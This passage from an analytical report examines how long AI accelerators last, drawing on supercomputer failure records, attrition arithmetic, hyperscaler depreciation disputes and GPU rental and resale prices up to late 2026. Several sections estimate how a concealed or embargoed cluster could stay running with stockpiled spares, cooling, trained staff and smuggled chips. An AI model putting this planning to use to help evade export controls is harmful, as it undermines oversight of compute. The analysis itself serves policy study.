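Titan also had failures that a yearly average hides, because a design or manufacturing fault can affect thousands of identical cards within a short time. Ostrouchov and colleagues report that Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. A national laboratory can ask the manufacturer to fix such a fault, but the owner of a cluster outside regulation probably can't.

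Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory bought a second set of 27,000. This counts against a three-year limit, since under that limit nearly all the original chips would have needed replacing before the machine shut down. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the laboratory could have replaced several thousand cards over the years without outsiders noticing.

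Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, is the best direct test of the architect's claim because its chips are used more heavily than those he described. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) report in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* that its GPUs spend five to six years in intensive use, busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, before the operator moves them to lighter work for several more years. The study therefore spreads the carbon emissions from manufacturing the machine's 1,456 H100s over ten years.

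Léobet and colleagues give no count of failures, so their study doesn't show how many of the original chips reach year six. The ten-year life is also a projection for the H100s, which the operator installed in 2024. But the operator could not run this routine if its chips lasted only "one to two years" at 60 to 70 percent load.

Commercial clouds have kept GPUs for longer still. According to *On GPU Depreciation*, from the newsletter ornncompute, Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its K80, P100 and P40 machines after seven to nine years and its V100 machines after about seven and a half. These figures cover the time until Microsoft stopped offering each type of machine, and it may have replaced some cards before then.

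| Record | What it counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, H100 | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9.1% |
| Titan, all GPUs | First failure of either kind | About 4% |
| Titan, bottom cage, warmest GPUs | Loss from the survival curve over six years | At most 8.2% |
| Titan, bottom cage, coolest GPUs | Loss from the survival curve over six years | At most 1.7% |
| Delta, A100 | Replaced cards (four) | 0.36% (0.1 to 0.9%) |
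| Delta, H100 | Replaced cards (two) | 0.82% (0.1 to 3%) |
| Second-hand V100s | Replaced GPUs (one) | 0.8% (0.02 to 4.4%) |

Attrition of 0.5 to 2 percent a year best fits these records for well-cooled chips in their first five or six years. The 9 percent figure is still a useful pessimistic case because Titan's warmest chips came close to it.

### Hardware that nobody can service

All these machines had staff who could replace failed cards. A cluster underwater or in orbit might not, and a concealed cluster may have only a few people with access.

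In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick tested servers without maintenance by lowering a sealed steel container of 855 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Microsoft ran another 135 servers on land as a control group. After about two years, six of the underwater servers (0.7 percent) and eight of those on land (5.9 percent) had failed. Microsoft's engineers thought the likely reasons for the difference were the dry nitrogen inside the container, which prevents corrosion, and the absence of people bumping into equipment. The counts are small, and these were ordinary data-center servers, not GPU machines, which run much hotter. Still, the trial is evidence that servers can do well without maintenance if their owner controls the environment and can tolerate a few failures.

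Radiation is an additional threat in orbit. For Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI satellites, Google tested its Trillium TPU in a proton beam and published the results in 2025. It expected a shielded chip to absorb 750 rads over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads. Google saw no permanent failures from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rads, the highest level it tested and 20 times the expected five-year dose.

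Radiation damage is therefore unlikely to make a TPU fail within five years. A proton beam can't test for other causes of failure, such as launch vibration, years of heating and cooling, or a fault in the satellite's power supply or radiators. The start-up Starcloud also gives its computing satellites a life of about five years, but it bases this on how long it expects the Nvidia chips on board to last, so its figure isn't independent evidence of chip lifespan.

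### From attrition to survivors

If a constant share a of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − a)^t. The table also gives the share of eight-chip servers in which all eight chips still work after ten years, which is the chip survival rate raised to the eighth power.

| Attrition rate | Chips left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Complete eight-chip servers after 10 years |
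|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 67% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 0.05% |

A cluster that loses 2 percent of its chips a year would take 34 years to lose half of them. At 9 percent, it would take a little over seven. After a decade at 2 percent, a cluster that started with 10,000 chips would still have about 8,200, more than enough for many purposes. But four out of five servers would be missing at least one chip, so the operator would have to move working GPUs between servers to make complete sets, or use software that tolerates missing chips.

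An owner who expects to lose access to chips can buy spares in advance. Keeping 10,000 chips running for ten years takes about 500 spares at an annual attrition rate of 0.5 percent, 2,000 at 2 percent and 9,000 at 9 percent, assuming that chips in storage don't deteriorate. The spares add about a fifth to the initial cost of the chips at 2 percent attrition and nearly double it at 9 percent.

The largest uncertainty is in the last years. The arithmetic assumes a constant failure rate, but Titan's warm chips failed faster as they aged. Nobody has run an H100 for ten years, because the chip has existed for only about four. A shared defect could also disable many chips at once, including any spares from the same batch.

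### Without warranty, spares or trained staff

New chips usually come with a warranty, and the builders of the V100 cluster note that data centers tend to keep GPUs for about three years, in line with the warranty period. This may be one reason three years sounds like a natural lifespan, although a chip doesn't fail because its warranty has ended. An owner without a warranty has to pay for each replacement or find someone to repair the chip. Independent workshops in China already repair restricted Nvidia chips.

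Other server parts also need replacing, and a server without them may sit idle even if its GPUs work. In the V100 cluster, seven of the eight replaced parts were processors and network cards. These are cheaper than advanced accelerators and have more suppliers, so an embargoed owner can buy them openly. The owner of a concealed cluster can stock up on them in advance and attract less suspicion than a GPU buyer would.

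Trained staff may matter more than spare GPUs. Most incidents in the V100 cluster needed only a restart, but someone has to recognize which ones. The team warns that operators without vendor support must learn to diagnose faults themselves or accept that they will replace more parts. Cui and colleagues simulated a training job on 800 GPUs with a 1 percent chance each hour that a GPU would fail. The job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20 percent, if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5 percent if it took five minutes. Slow repairs can therefore tie up as many GPUs as an operator would lose in ten years at 2 percent attrition a year.

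Software updates are another form of vendor support. Cui and colleagues attribute some of the H100's better hardware reliability to improvements in Nvidia's drivers, the software a computer uses to control the GPU. An owner who can't get updates can keep using a version that works, but may have to live with any faults it has.

A cut-off owner can slow the losses by keeping the chips cool, as the Titan record suggests, and by testing them hard while replacements are still available. The type of work also affects how disruptive each failure is. When a chip fails in a cluster that answers users' requests, the other servers can keep working. A large training run needs every chip to work at the same time, so the owner needs spare servers, frequently saved copies of the model and people who can restart the job at any hour.

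## Company accounts: the 2025 dispute over depreciation

The companies that own the most accelerators state in every annual report how long they expect to use their servers. Their auditors have to accept this figure, called the book life, and changing it by a year can move profit by billions of dollars. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the book life of most of its servers, while Amazon shortened it for some of its own. By November, the investor Michael Burry was calling the longer lives a fraud.

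### How the book lives changed

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the book lives of their servers and network equipment in recent years, most of them more than once. According to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the accounting website The Footnotes Analyst, server lives of three or four years used to be common and are now five or six. ("Hyperscaler" is the industry's word for the companies with the largest data centers.)

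Amazon and Meta have reported dollar figures for their changes to equipment useful lives. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* collect these figures from the companies' filings.

| Company | In effect from | Change in book life | Stated effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, network equipment from 5 to 6 | Depreciation down $3.6 billion, net loss $2.8 billion smaller |
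| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | Depreciation down $3.2 billion, net income up $2.5 billion |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment from 6 to 5 years | Depreciation up $1.4 billion, net income down $1.0 billion |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment from 4 to 5 years to 5.5 | Depreciation down $2.92 billion, net income up $2.59 billion |

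Amazon attributed the 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data-center designs. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, it attributed the cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. In its results for the end of 2024, Meta gave no reason for its extension beyond having completed an assessment of useful lives.

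Amazon also stopped using some equipment before its book life ended. Deep Quarry, a newsletter by the accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky, reports that these early retirements led to $920 million of accelerated depreciation in the last quarter of 2024. The equipment wasn't necessarily AI hardware.

The useful-life extensions before 2025 are weak evidence about accelerators. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) points out that companies usually set one useful life for all servers and network gear when ordinary processors filled many of their data centers, then kept applying it as the share of GPUs grew. Usvyatsky thinks the fair criticism is that they failed to revisit the estimate as the mix changed. Amazon's 2025 cut is better evidence because Amazon made it with AI in mind and still chose five years.

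### Does Meta's 5.5 years cover AI servers?

Meta did not specify in its filings whether its depreciation change covered AI servers. In January 2025 it wrote that the change applied to "certain servers and network assets", and in its 2025 annual report it wrote "most" instead of "certain".

The size of the saving doesn't settle the dispute either. When a company changes a book life, accounting rules require it to leave past charges unchanged and spread the remaining book value over the remaining years. Take a two-year-old server that cost $10,000 and had a five-year life. The company has already charged $4,000 and would have charged the other $6,000 at $2,000 a year for three years. With a 5.5-year life, it spreads the $6,000 over three and a half years at $1,714 a year, a saving of $286 a year, or 2.9 percent of the purchase price.

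Meta owned $68.4 billion of servers and network equipment at the end of 2024, measured at purchase price, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. If all of it had been two years old with a five-year life, extending that life to 5.5 years would have cut depreciation by about $2 billion in the first year, well below the $2.92 billion Meta stated. Some of the equipment was therefore probably on a four-year life, which fits the "four to five years" in Meta's 2024 report. For a two-year-old server, going from a four-year life to 5.5 years cuts depreciation in the first year by 10.7 percent of the purchase price. About $27 billion of such equipment, 40 percent of the total, could account for the whole $2.92 billion, even if none of it were AI servers.

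Meta's wording still suggests that AI servers are included. Meta applied the new life to most of its equipment and mentioned no exception for AI, whereas Amazon singled out a subset of its equipment and gave AI as the reason. But this is an inference, and 5.5 years is not a measured lifespan for Meta's GPUs.

### More profit, the same cash

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers at the start of every year. Each year's batch brings in $4 billion a year after running costs and still works six years later. The table leaves out tax and interest, and the figures are invented.

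| Year | Cash flow | Profit with a 3-year book life | Profit with a 6-year book life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$6.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2 | −$2.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 3 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 5 | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 6 | $14.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
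| Total | $24.0 billion | $34.0 billion | $49.0 billion |

Using a six-year life instead of a three-year life adds $15 billion to reported profit over six years but brings in no extra cash. The difference is recorded on the balance sheet as undepreciated server cost. If all the servers became worthless at the end of year six, the company would have to write off $25 billion with the six-year life and $10 billion with the three-year life.

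If a company spends the same amount on GPUs every year, its profit by year six is the same whether it depreciates them over three years or six, because a sixth of the price of six batches equals a third of the price of three. So the choice of book life matters most while spending is growing, which is why it became controversial during a building boom, and it will matter much less if spending levels off.

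In the first two years of the example, the company reports a profit while it runs down its cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all burned cash in the September quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Amazon burns cash, Intel flags weak PC demand*, and several large technology companies have turned to borrowing. Apart from any effect on tax, changing the book life would not have reduced that burn.

### Burry's case

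Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies write off Nvidia hardware over five or six years, although Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the hardware's real economic life is two to three. He based his estimate of $176 billion in understated depreciation on that difference. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his estimate that this inflated profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta.

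Burry's arithmetic is reasonable if one accepts his short chip lives. Cutting a chip's book life from six years to three adds a sixth of its price to depreciation in each of those three years, so a gap of $176 billion over three years requires about $350 billion of hardware. If two-thirds of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 goes on hardware, that year's purchases alone would open a gap of about $180 billion by the end of 2028, and Burry's total now looks low if he is right about the lives.

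Roytburg also cites a September 2025 estimate by The Economist that a three-year life would cut the yearly pre-tax profits of five large companies by $26 billion, or about 8 percent. A two-year life would double that reduction, which comes to $156 billion over three years, not far from Burry's figure.

The dispute is about the two to three years, and the evidence for that number is much weaker than the arithmetic. Jim Morrow, the founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, told Roytburg that companies had lengthened book lives just as Nvidia moved to releasing chips every 12 to 18 months, which should make hardware obsolete faster. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, put the true economic life at one or two years. He dismissed continued demand for three-year-old H100s, saying that a few companies were subsidizing computing for their users. Both argue from the release schedule,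 which doesn't determine whether an old chip still covers its running cost. Morrow also holds no long positions in technology and gains if investors adopt his view.

Accounting depreciation is easy to confuse with loss of value. Morrow, for example, says that a $35 billion stack of GPUs costs a billion dollars in depreciation every month it sits without power, which implies a life of just under three years. But companies don't depreciate construction in progress until they put the assets into service, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), a shortened version of Usvyatsky's analysis. GPUs waiting for a grid connection may therefore add nothing to reported depreciation. They still get older relative to the newest chips, so in this case the accounts could understate the loss of value by more than Burry claims.

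Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, almost a third of its net property, according to edgar.tools (2026). Not all of these assets are hardware, but depreciation will rise when they enter service, whatever book life the companies choose.

### The replies

In a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts, Nvidia rejected comparisons with Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds. It argued that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years based on how long the chips last and how heavily they use them. This is only weak support for those periods, because they are what Burry disputes and because Nvidia sells the chips and benefits if buyers expect them to last.

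The accounting rules provide a better answer to the charge of fraud. Under US rules, a useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to benefit from an asset. Two companies can own the same chip and legitimately use different lives if one runs it harder, cools it less well or plans to replace it sooner. Usvyatsky explains that an estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or if the company broke the accounting rules. A company that later improves its estimate changes its depreciation charges from that point on. She still expected companies with six-year lives for GPUs to follow Amazon and shorten them.

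Cooper adds that the difference in yearly depreciation between a short life and a long one may be smaller than it looks. A company that plans to sell a chip after three years should depreciate only the part of the price it won't recover. If a $40,000 chip will sell for $16,000 after three years, the yearly charge is $8,000. A company that keeps the same chip for six years and expects no resale value charges $6,667 a year, only 17 percent less. This defence depends on a decent resale price, and the critics point to used H100s selling at less than half the price of new ones by their third year.

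The companies mostly point to continued use of older GPUs. Meta did not respond to Roytburg and Oracle declined to comment, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an October 2026 interview that the company would probably keep using GPUs after it had fully depreciated them. His reason, quoted in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026), was that computing is scarce and even an H100 is worth more than it was a year before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

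Zuckerberg's claim is relevant to the chips' economic life, although he has an obvious interest in making it. It also reflects conditions during a shortage. If the shortage ends, the same chips could become unprofitable before the end of their 5.5-year depreciation period.

Feeley uses Zuckerberg's cost of roughly $15 billion a gigawatt to show how the write-off period affects annual cost, which is $2.7 billion over 5.5 years and $3.75 billion over four. He takes the $15 billion to include the chips, but it probably does not, since it is close to the $14 billion that Epoch AI gives for the building, power and cooling alone. Epoch AI's figure for computing hardware is $30 billion, which comes to $5.5 billion a year over 5.5 years and $7.5 billion over four. On that figure, the choice between the two periods would change reported cost by $2 billion a year for each gigawatt.

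He also says that an owner mostly pays running costs once the chip is written off, while a renter keeps paying the full price. The comparison with renting is sound, but an owner who paid cash pays only running costs from the day after the purchase, not from the date the chip is written off.

### The subsidy argument

Mihir Kshirsagar, who wrote the Princeton CITP analysis that gives chips a life of one to three years, is more concerned with competition than with misled shareholders. He argues that long book lives help the large cloud companies and their AI partners win customers before the real costs appear. Suppose Microsoft spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on hardware that lasts three years. That hardware costs about $13 billion a year, but with a six-year book life Microsoft reports only $6.5 billion. Kshirsagar thinks the difference lets Microsoft subsidize OpenAI,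 which can then price its models low while business customers are choosing a supplier. By the time the full depreciation appears in the accounts, three to six years later, those customers have built their systems around one company and find it expensive to leave.

The argument's weakness is that the $6.5 billion is an accounting difference, not cash. Microsoft has paid $40 billion for the hardware under either schedule and can't spend the difference on discounts. The argument works only indirectly, if higher reported profits make it easier to raise capital or make managers willing to accept lower prices. Kshirsagar does list cheaper capital as an advantage. A company with plenty of cash could also set low prices under any depreciation schedule if it thought the customers were worth it.

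His evidence for the short life has problems too. For physical life, he relies on the unnamed Google architect, whose claim doesn't fit the failure records. For obsolescence, he cites Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product that runs inference four to five times as fast as an H100, but an owner with spare power can keep running the H100 alongside it. He invites corrections, and the argument about competition would still hold, though less strongly, if GPUs had a longer useful life.

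Kshirsagar compares AI chips to fiber-optic cable, which buyers picked up cheaply after the telecoms bust of 2001 and used for decades. He doubts that AI chips would give newcomers the same chance, because three-year-old chips can't compete with a rival's current ones. That is true of a company fighting for the same customers, but the owner of a secret cluster doesn't have to match anyone's price. If it can't get new chips, a glut of old ones could be very useful to it.

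### The argument in late 2026

Cooper, writing in September 2026, doesn't find the book lives unreasonable. He thinks managers have some incentive to be realistic, because if they set a life too long, they must later explain a higher charge or a loss to investors. He gives Amazon's $920 million as an example. He objects instead to two accounting rules.

US rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, while international rules do when a part's cost is significant. For example, a $400,000 server might contain $290,000 of accelerators that last four years and $110,000 of other parts that last eight (invented lives). Depreciating them separately gives an expense of $72,500 plus $13,750, or $86,250 a year, for the first four years. A company that uses a cost-weighted average life of 5.1 years records $78,400 a year. Even with honest estimates, it reports 9 percent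 less depreciation in the early years, when the accelerators are losing their value.

The other rule, which affected Meta's saving, is that a change of estimate applies only from the time it is made. If a company writes off a $40,000 chip over six years and learns at the end of year three that the chip will last only four, it has charged $6,667 a year and must charge the remaining $20,000 in year four. The annual charge triples even though only the forecast has changed. The increase makes up for three years of charges that were too low, and isn't a sign that the chip suddenly became obsolete.

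In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), the accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn about its age. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals and, by his account, does not rent computing power to outsiders. He concludes that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not earn enough. In a shorter version in Forbes, he calls for a fleet table that investors can audit.

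Rajgopal separates three questions:

- Does the company spread the cost too slowly? If chips wear out sooner than it assumes, its profits are too high.
- Does it spend enough to keep up? This can take more money than the depreciation charge.
- Does the investment earn more than it costs to fund?

The three questions can have different answers for the same chip. For example, a five-year book life is correct for a $40,000 chip that lasts exactly five years. If the chip earns $8,500 a year after running costs, the company reports a profit of $500 a year. That is a 2.5 percent return on the chip's average book value of $20,000, far below the 8 percent that Brightman charges for capital, so the purchase was a mistake even though the accounting is right. Most of the public argument since Burry's post has been about the first question but has relied on evidence about the other two.

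Meta reported that the total purchase cost of its servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025. At least 30 percent of the fleet by cost was therefore less than a year old at the end of the year, and more if Meta scrapped anything. Very little of its AI hardware can have reached 5.5 years. The continued use of old chips is evidence, but only from a small, early part of the fleet, bought before the boom.

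Microsoft has since raised the book life of its offices and data centers from 15 years to 25, which cuts the yearly charge on a new building by 40 percent. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, based the decision on operating history and expected use. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* attributes the announcement to the results call of October 2026, but PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) had reported longer data-center lives in July, so the decision probably predates the call. ServerNews mentions no change for servers, and it cites an Uptime Institute study that puts the typical working life of a data center at 10 to 15 years.

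### Maintenance spending

A cluster's owner has to replace a chip when it fails or is no longer good enough, and neither date depends on the chip's book life. The number that matters to the owner is maintenance spending, the money needed each year to keep the cluster at its current level.

The idea comes from Warren Buffett's 1986 letter to shareholders. He started with reported profit, added back depreciation, and subtracted the spending a business needs to keep its competitive position and sales volume. He admitted that this last amount can only be estimated. Rajgopal notes that many investors use depreciation instead, which works well enough when technology and prices are stable.

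Brightman also told Fortune (2026) that most of the cloud companies' spending only replaces old hardware. His view fits Buffett's definition, which includes the cost of keeping up with rivals. An owner who needs a fixed amount of computing spends much less. The example below uses 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or $300 million in total, with the attrition rates from the failure records.

| Yearly amount | Cost |
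|---|---|
| Depreciation over six years | $50 million |
| Depreciation over three years | $100 million |
| Replacing failed chips at 2 percent attrition | $6 million |
| Replacing failed chips at 9 percent attrition | $27 million |
| Replacing a third of the chips to keep up with rivals | $100 million |

The first two rows differ only in accounting. The other three rows are chip purchases, and they differ by a factor of 17 depending on what the owner is trying to maintain. Burry and Brightman mostly describe the last row. For a cluster that only has to keep running, depreciation over six years is about eight times the actual spending on chips at 2 percent attrition.

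A large company's book life also reflects its decision to replace working hardware with something better. Amazon can buy new chips whenever it likes and still expects to use its AI servers for around five years. An embargoed owner who couldn't buy replacements would presumably keep them longer. Companies gain from long estimates, so these figures are better evidence against very short lives than for long ones.

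A company can change the depreciation periods in its accounts more easily than its spending patterns. Microsoft put about 75 percent of its capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 into short-lived assets such as processors and GPUs, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. That is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that hardware is about two-thirds of the price of a site. Microsoft's figure doesn't separate replacements from additions, so an outsider can't calculate maintenance spending from it.

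Company accounts are also too coarse to reveal chips diverted to a concealed cluster. Ten thousand H100s would be 0.3 percent of Meta's servers and network equipment. Alphabet discloses only that servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure. An inspector looking for missing chips would need serial numbers and delivery records.

An embargo also changes what an old chip is worth. Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's exit value, what a buyer would pay for it, from its replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing today. A $50,000 B300 does 2.27 times the eight-bit work of an H100, so the work of one H100 costs about $22,000 to replace, well below its original price of $30,000. If smugglers charge $100,000 for the B300, the replacement value rises to $44,000. The H100 would then be worth more to an embargoed owner than when it was new, even if the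 owner had written it down to zero.

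## Market prices: what older accelerators rent and sell for

An old accelerator has two market prices. The rental price is what a customer pays to use it for an hour, usually including power, cooling and the rest of the server. The resale price is what a buyer pays to own it. If the rental price is above the running cost, the chip's economic life isn't over. The resale price also depends on what the chip is expected to earn over the rest of its life, because a sensible buyer won't pay more than that.

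Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the cluster of second-hand V100s, list a used H100 at $18,500 in March 2026. A buyer who rents it out at $2 an hour for 60 percent of the year, and pays the earlier example's running costs of 45 cents an hour all year, would take in $10,512 a year and spend $3,942, leaving $6,570. At 10 percent interest, the buyer would need about three and a half years to recover the $18,500. The H100 was already more than three years old, so the price makes sense only if the chip stays profitable until about seven years after its release, or longer if rents fall. If the buyer can rent it out for every hour of the year, it needs to stay profitable only until about five years after its release.

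### The decline up to 2025

H100 rents peaked during the shortage that followed the chip's release. According to Princeton CITP, they then fell 70 percent, from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. On December 17, 2025, an index from Silicon Data, a company that sells GPU price data, stood at $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100. SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts had reached its low of $1.70 in October.

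That same December, Gil Luria warned that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their value within three to four years, which implies a loss of 38 to 54 percent every year. In AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), the estimate is based on the speed of Nvidia's releases, with no sales records to support it. AFP also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that nobody wanted Hopper chips once Blackwell was out, and that there were "not many" circumstances in which Hopper was fine. Huang had Blackwell chips to sell, so he had a reason to disparage the old ones.

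Nvidia responded to such worries by saying that older chips find second-hand buyers. In the Princeton note, Kshirsagar argued that this market had too few buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center hardware a year, and the businesses that might buy it used were far smaller. Most companies rent their computing and have nowhere to put a used H100, so the likely buyers are largely the same cloud companies that would be selling. He also expected each new generation to push down the price of the last, just as Tesla's price cuts pushed down the price of used Teslas, which lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year.

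The used GPU market appears small, even by the estimate of a company that gains from a busy one. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) values the GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, less than 2 percent of Nvidia's sales in either year. A new marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), but its opening is little evidence of trading volume.

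Kshirsagar's claim that rents had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin was less convincing. At the running cost above, an H100 that is busy 60 percent of the time costs 75 cents per rented hour, and the $2.10 rent is nearly three times that. Cloud companies also have to pay for staff and sales, so the real margin was smaller, but an H100 at the bottom of the market was still some way from the end of its economic life. Fortune reported that month that the research firm Alpine Macro already thought fears about depreciation were overstated.

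### The reversal of 2026

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses price data from Ornn, reports that H100 and B200 rents fell further in the first quarter, to about 23 percent below their January level, and began to recover in April and May.

How much rents rose depends on the index. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) uses Silicon Data's index. Silicon Data (2025) announced on December 29 that it had added providers, changed its method and recalculated past values, so its 2026 readings may not match the $2.10 from earlier that month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed rentals with advertised prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week* repeats a figure from a user of X. Huang welcomed that figure, calling Nvidia computing "fungible, durable and highly rentable". The last reading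 comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data, before the overhaul | Princeton CITP |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data, after the overhaul | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| Early August 2026 | Close to $3 | Silicon Data, after the overhaul | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
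| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Unnamed index | Asianet Newsable |
| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals at specialist AI clouds | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" price, unnamed index | EconoTimes |

In the same week of October, advertised prices were 29 percent above completed rentals. That gap is nearly as large as the H100's rise over the whole year, so prices from different dates can be compared reliably only within one series. In late October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used Ornn's data to compare rents with those in January. According to its account in Asianet Newsable, rents had risen 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200, and the six-year-old A100 also cost more. Each rent was 9 to 143 percent higher than if it had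 declined evenly over six years. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100 as growth since January, but these are probably the gaps from the even decline, mislabeled. As a venture investor in AI companies, a16z gains if people believe that chips keep their value.

The H100's rent has recovered only a small part of its fall. At $2.95, it is still more than 60 percent below its peak, but it is 6.6 times the running cost of 45 cents. If the rent now halves every two years, it will reach the running cost in 2032, when the design is over nine years old. If it halves every year, it will do so in 2029, when the design is almost seven years old.

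### What the sellers say

Huang's view of old chips has changed along with the market. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that he said at Nvidia's Berlin conference in October 2026 that the cycle people once thought lasted four years probably lasts eight or more. In March 2025 he was trying to sell Blackwell to owners of Hopper, but by late 2026 he was trying to persuade lenders that Nvidia chips would hold their value. Both statements suited Nvidia when he made them, and neither deserves much weight without price data.

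Mark Zuckerberg's remark that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier is better supported. Feeley dates it to a podcast of October 12, 2026. A year before, one-year H100 contracts were at their $1.70 low, and four days after the podcast the index of completed rentals stood at $2.74. These are different measures, but prices almost certainly rose. Meta, too, benefits from the claim, because it gives its hardware a long book life. Feeley would give the most weight to used-chip prices, since managers can't set them.

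Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI computing, went further and said that H100s now rent for more than they did when new. That is wrong for the short-term rentals that once cost over $8 an hour, but it can be right for long contracts, which started out much cheaper. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on November 17 that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The cloud company IREN told investors much the same about its own H100s, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Both companies are sellers, and "up to" describes the best renewals. But Amazon also raised its rate for reserved H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?*.

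The investor Gavin Baker attributes the rise to better software and cheaper models, which get more useful output from each hour of a chip's time and so make the hour worth more. Kress said that the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers, had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. After that drop, a renter who pays 35 percent more for an H100 has to produce about 3.4 times as many tokens an hour to keep the same margin. Better software may have made that possible, or renters may be accepting thinner margins in the hope of growth, in which case the higher rents won't last.

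### November and December

Rents fell first for the newest chips. SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and the GB300, a version sold in large racks, fell 10 percent in November, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large clusters with fast networks.

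At about that time, SpaceX cut its prices for small customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report that Sen cites in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53.

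Even $5 is probably about twice what an H200 rented for in January. H100 rents had not fallen with Blackwell's either, and rose 2.1 percent in the week to November 28. But they could plausibly fall next year, because 50,000 chips from a single lease would be a lot for the market to absorb at once, and SpaceX plans to install more of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027.

### Resale values and the eBay prices

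On September 16, 2026, Silicon Data put the resale value of a B200 at 158 percent of its launch price. The H100 had kept more than half of its value and the A100 about 25 percent, according to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026). Luria's estimate would leave a $30,000 H100 worth $3,000 to $4,500 after three to four years, while Silicon Data's figure implies more than $15,000 after nearly four.

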